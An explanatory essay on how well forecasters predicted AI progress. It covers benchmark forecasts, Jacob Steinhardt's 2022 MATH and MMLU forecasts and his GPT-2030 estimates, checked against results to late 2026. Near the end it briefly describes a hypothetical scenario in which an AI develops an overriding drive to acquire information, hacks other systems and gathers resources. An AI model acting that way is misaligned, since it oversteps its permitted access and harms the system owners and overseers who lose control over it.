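| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering (1 = expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after publication, so that row may be slightly off.)

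Several things limit what this shows. The respondents were forecasting one year ahead, not four, and they were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was also partly luck, because the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% too high afterwards.

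Other people forecasting the same benchmark did far worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

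The largest miss was again in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

So there is good evidence that forecasters lean towards caution, but this varies a lot between groups and subjects. An early analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak signs that users had expected more progress than occurred. Metaculus later analysed its whole record on AI and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Hypermind's forecasters were too optimistic about adversarial CIFAR-10. The large misses are mostly about what language models can do, especially in mathematics, and how much money they earn.

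### Forecasts revised in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* and where Lifland is a forecaster, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

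Their forecasts had meanwhile begun to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

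The big change came in November, when METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029.

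Only part of this counts as a forecasting error. The speed-up is a miss if METR is right, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The new date is a forecast too, so it can't yet show that the old one was wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought they should have made many of these revisions months earlier, based on evidence the companies had already published.

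### Where the positions part

One disagreement is about how many separate mistakes the forecasters made. The same advances in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so two benchmarks over four annual rounds don't provide eight independent tests of the forecasters. Both official results for 2023, for example, used GPT-4. The same issue affects the XPT's four AI outcomes. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If a single cause drove them all, the chance could have been as high as about 1 in 43. For the experts, the range is 1 in 500 to 1 in 12.

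The errors probably stem mostly from a single cause, so a long list of beaten benchmarks is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. But a shared cause makes the errors harder to dismiss as bad luck on one odd test. A forecaster who underestimates how fast language models improve will be wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together, and will stay wrong until they correct that belief.

People also disagree about whether errors over a few years should change forecasts for the next few decades. In 2022 one forecaster argued that because all the misses were in the same direction, people should expect human-level AI sooner as well. Another replied that a few data points couldn't support much of a change, although MATH was one reason they had moved their own median forecast earlier, to about 2050.

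It is reasonable to treat forecasts of benchmark scores separately from longer-run forecasts about AI. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect transformative AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting benchmarks than people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on existential risk.

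Sempere suggests that skill at short-range forecasting might even hurt long-range forecasts. People who forecast events a few months ahead learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that lesson could mislead them over ten years. This fits the superforecasters' record on AI, but so does a lack of knowledge about the field. The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

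## How Steinhardt changed his forecasting, and how GPT-2030 stands

In August 2021 Steinhardt found Hypermind's forecast of 52% on MATH by June 2025 surprisingly high, because the best system at the time scored 6.9%. Less than a year later, Minerva scored within two points of that forecast. Steinhardt concluded that he and most other people had badly underestimated the rate of progress. He urged machine-learning researchers to practice by forecasting the next year's scores, and in July 2022 he published his own forecasts. A year after that, he tried to forecast what large language models will be able to do in 2030, which is much harder.

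### The July 2022 forecasts

Steinhardt worked out the forecasts with his research group in about an hour. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down first estimates, discussed them and revised them.

The best score on MATH had risen by an average of roughly 2.9 points a month over about 15 months, though nearly all of the rise came from a single jump with Minerva. Another twelve months at that pace would take the score from 50.3% to 85.1%. Steinhardt expected a slowdown, because scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly at first and then more slowly. He guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gives 50.3 + 0.6 × 34.8, or about 71%.

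He also listed improvements that someone could plausibly make within a year. Steinhardt thought a better way of choosing among Minerva's many attempts at each problem could easily add 8 points, and perhaps as many as 25. More mathematical training text might add 5, and better prompting for step-by-step reasoning another 3 to 5. Many of the remaining errors also looked fixable. About 30% were calculation errors, and he estimated that Minerva could produce the right answer to around 80% of the problems given enough attempts.

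Steinhardt also considered it possible that nobody would try to improve results on MATH. Developers had published about 1.7 leading language models a year. If such releases arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. After allowing for papers aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at about 12%.

| Approach | MATH score for June 2023 |
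|---|---|
| Trend continues at full pace | 85.1% |
| Trend slows to 60% of that pace | about 71% |
| Listed improvements: "easy to imagine" | above 64% |
| Listed improvements: "fairly plausible" | above 71% |
| Steinhardt's final median | about 73% |
| Actual result | 69.6% |

For MMLU, Steinhardt noticed that combining the strengths of existing models could already beat the record of 67.5%, held by DeepMind's Chinchilla. Minerva scored 75% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model with both strengths would gain about 20 points on a third of the test, or 6.7 points overall, and so score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was 72.5%, which he said at the time seemed too low. His own median was close to 83%, and the result was 86.4%.

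### How he scored himself

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. Both are near the middle, though he acknowledged that two results are a very small sample.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed the gain on MATH roughly as follows:

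- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from GPT-4 being larger than Minerva
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
- 2 points from more training data overall
- minus 1 point from less training on mathematical text in particular

These are guesses, because OpenAI had published few details about GPT-4, but they exposed two gaps in his reasoning. He had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. He had also thought of step-by-step reasoning mainly as something to improve when a model answers questions, but most of this gain probably came from training. Better selection among attempts, which he had thought the most promising improvement, appeared only in the score that he excluded from the contest.

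So his forecast was accurate partly because one gain took the place of another. That is a reason to give some weight to overall trends, which forecasters can use without correctly predicting the next improvement.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasting

Steinhardt named this idea in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, a June 2023 post. To make a zeroth-order forecast, a forecaster starts from the best current system and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable. Steinhardt thought people often do this without noticing, and so underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. To make a first-order forecast, a forecaster measures how fast things have been improving, extends that rate, and adjusts for reasons to expect a slowdown or speed-up. The terms come from mathematics, where a zeroth-order approximation uses only a curve's current value and a first-order one also uses its slope.

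Steinhardt opens the post with GPT-4, which had surprised many people, and then recalls that Minerva's mathematical ability had surprised both him and many competitive forecasters. He thus uses the earlier miss to support his new method, but it's awkward evidence because anyone extrapolating the flat MATH trend in 2021 would have been misled too. The miss shows that intuition was a poor guide, but trend extrapolation has a better record on this benchmark only after Minerva.

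Steinhardt thought zeroth-order forecasts had some value. He noted that many people amazed by ChatGPT would already have been impressed if they had tried text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model with a less convenient interface. Knowing what current systems could do would have removed much of the surprise.

### The estimates for 2030

GPT-2030 is Steinhardt's name for a hypothetical system with the abilities, computing resources and speed that he projected for large language models in 2030. His ranges cover the middle half of his probability distribution, and he warned that they were probably too narrow.

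| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, compared with human thinking | 5 times | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work the training hardware could do | 1.8 million years | 0.4 to 10 million years |
| Learning shared between copies, per day | 2,500 years | not given |

The second estimate is based on the fact that, after training a model, a company can use the same computers to run copies of it. Steinhardt started with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations, and producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computation would produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. He assumed that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, which comes to roughly 260 million tokens a year without breaks. At that rate, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would be about 3,400 years of thinking.

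He then projected that a leading model in 2030 would take about 10²⁸ calculations to train, around 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training is most efficient when model size and the amount of data each grow as the square root of the number of calculations. Each token would then take about 180 times as many calculations to produce, and the calculations used for training would be enough to produce about 180 times as many tokens. That raises the 3,400 years to about 620,000.

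GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years. Finally, Steinhardt lowered the factor from 180 to about 100 because developers were running out of good text. His rounded inputs give about 1.4 million years, not his estimate of 1.8 million, but the difference is small next to the range of 0.4 to 10 million.

At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. One reader calculated that matching their output would take about 40 million people working normal hours. The learning estimate uses the same hardware, which could run at least a million copies at human speed. If each copy learned for a day and they shared the results, together they would gain a million days of experience, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500 years.

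He expected this labour to have the largest effect in mathematics, where a system needs no laboratory and can check its own proofs. He also expected GPT-2030 to be bad at some things people find easy, to have to wait for real-world experiments, and to get stuck sometimes.

### How the predictions stand in December 2026

The predictions are about 2030, so those that have not come true yet may still do so. Several already have.

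**Mathematics.** Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. He gave it a 50% chance of passing a test in which it and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would each be given five random theorem statements from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. To pass, GPT2030 would have to prove more of them than the median professor, and be faster than the median on the ones it proved.

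This prediction has almost certainly come true, more than three years early. Nobody seems to have run the contest, but AI has done harder things. According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem in discrete geometry, a field close to combinatorics. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that in October AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them open for decades. These successes don't show how often AI would prove a randomly chosen theorem, but most of the professors would be working outside their own speciality, and the median one seems unlikely to win.

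The Olympiad forecast was also too slow. Steinhardt quoted a Metaculus median of 2028 for an AI gold medal, and OpenAI and Google both reached that standard in July 2025. Even people forecasting a few months ahead have struggled. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but she found the result more ambiguous when she checked it for Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026*.

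**Working without help.** Steinhardt's "very rough" guess was that GPT-2030 could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it. OpenAI came close to claiming this in September 2026, when it said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

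Working under direction is a weaker standard than working unaided, however. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. OpenAI published a second report in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished research tasks with no intervention:

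| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents at OpenAI cannot yet be relied on for a research task that takes a full day, let alone several days. But their success rate on the longer tasks rose by 22 percentage points in seven months. If we use Steinhardt's method and assume the same pace of improvement, the success rate passes 50% around March 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because researchers may give agents different kinds of task by then, but his guess for 2030 now looks cautious.

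**Machine-learning research.** Steinhardt predicted that GPT-2030 would run experiments, plot the data and write up the results, while graduate students and research scientists chose the direction and judged the findings. This fairly describes OpenAI today, which says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company calling humans "still central to AI development".

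It could still turn out to be a bad forecast for 2030 if people are no longer needed for those jobs by then. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers sooner than that.

It is also unclear how much faster the science is going. eWeek noted that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI hit a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

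Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be superhuman at **coding and hacking**. The record on coding is uneven. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On hacking, 80,000 Hours reports that AI carried out elaborate attacks on real companies and found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, which is superhuman in at least one important respect.

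**Speed.** GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute in April 2023, roughly the human rate. A commenter later reported that a newer version ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after release, six times the human rate, before slowing to 1,200. The estimate of five times human speed was therefore realistic almost immediately. The estimate has also become less informative, because a reasoning model may write thousands of words before giving a short answer.

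Other predictions can't be judged yet. The estimate of 1.8 million years depends on how much computing power developers use for training in 2030. Steinhardt also gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own.

### The main objections

The most important objection was about timing. One commenter argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a system from 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so AI would reach GPT2030's abilities before 2030. First-order forecasting allows for speed-ups in principle, so the objection is to how Steinhardt applied the method.

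He doesn't seem to have answered it publicly in the original discussion, where his visible replies only fix details. One reply corrects a claim that the hardware could do 360,000 years of work in three days if each copy ran at 125 times human speed. The researcher Tom Davidson had noticed that this assumed more computing power than the hardware had. Under Steinhardt's own rule for how much output falls as speed rises, the right figure is about 14,400 years.

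Steinhardt did address the same argument in 2025, in a different discussion. In comments collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he argued that trend lines already include the help that researchers get from AI, so adding a further speed-up counts that help twice. Research engineers had told him that AI made them more than three times as productive. Other commenters doubted this, and one who programmed most days estimated the gain at 1.5 to 2 times. Steinhardt then clarified that he meant writing code, and agreed that algorithmic progress was not three times faster. He said engineers now spent their time waiting for experiments to finish, which more automation might not fix.

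His point about double counting is sound as long as AI's contribution grows steadily. If the contribution starts growing faster, the old trend line will be too low, and this now seems to be happening. Lifland and colleagues say METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress implies a speed-up from AI that is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd also published forecasts in March 2025 of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends simply continued, and progress turned out to be faster than they implied. First-order forecasting was clearly better than intuition, but it still underestimated AI.

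A second group of critics thought the predictions were far too bold. One researcher cited evidence that transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, learn shortcuts instead of general methods for solving problems. She doubted that more data or computing power would help. Others replied that seven years was long enough to find better designs. She agreed, but said that forecasters should state when their predictions rely on new ideas.

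Her request is reasonable, but her doubts about superhuman ability have not held up, at least in mathematics. The later gains came partly from a new approach, reasoning models. A trend in scores can account for such changes even when nobody can name them in advance, because earlier new ideas helped produce it.

Commenters also questioned particular estimates:

- **Learning.** People look for gaps in their knowledge and pursue a subject for years, whereas a model that learns from its users' questions does neither. On this view, "2,500 years of learning" says little about what the model would know. This seems right, and it makes the learning estimate the least meaningful of the three.
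- **Hacking.** Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Others answered that many routers and phones never receive the fixes.
- **Autonomy.** One commenter expected that a model able to work reliably for a day would soon manage weeks or months. Another thought it would still need to check in, as human employees do, because it would lose track of what its manager wanted.

### What Steinhardt wrote afterwards

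One early reply complained that the post ignored misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Steinhardt took up that subject a few months later, though not necessarily because of the complaint. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (Steinhardt, 2023) uses the hypothetical system as the starting point for four disaster scenarios. In one, an AI develops an overriding drive to acquire information, which leads it to hack other systems and gather resources.

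Steinhardt does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2024 or 2025 rounds of the Hypermind contest, though he may have done so in a talk or on social media. He discussed the first round in a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, and reviewed the second in August 2023. His forum posts under the username jsteinhardt, which run to March 2025, don't discuss the 2024 round, and his forum comments don't mention the 2024 or 2025 rounds.

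By then he was working on other things, including using language models to make forecasts, which he posted about in February 2024. That October he introduced Transluce, a research organisation he had co-founded. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, although researchers still need to find out how well AI does on other kinds.
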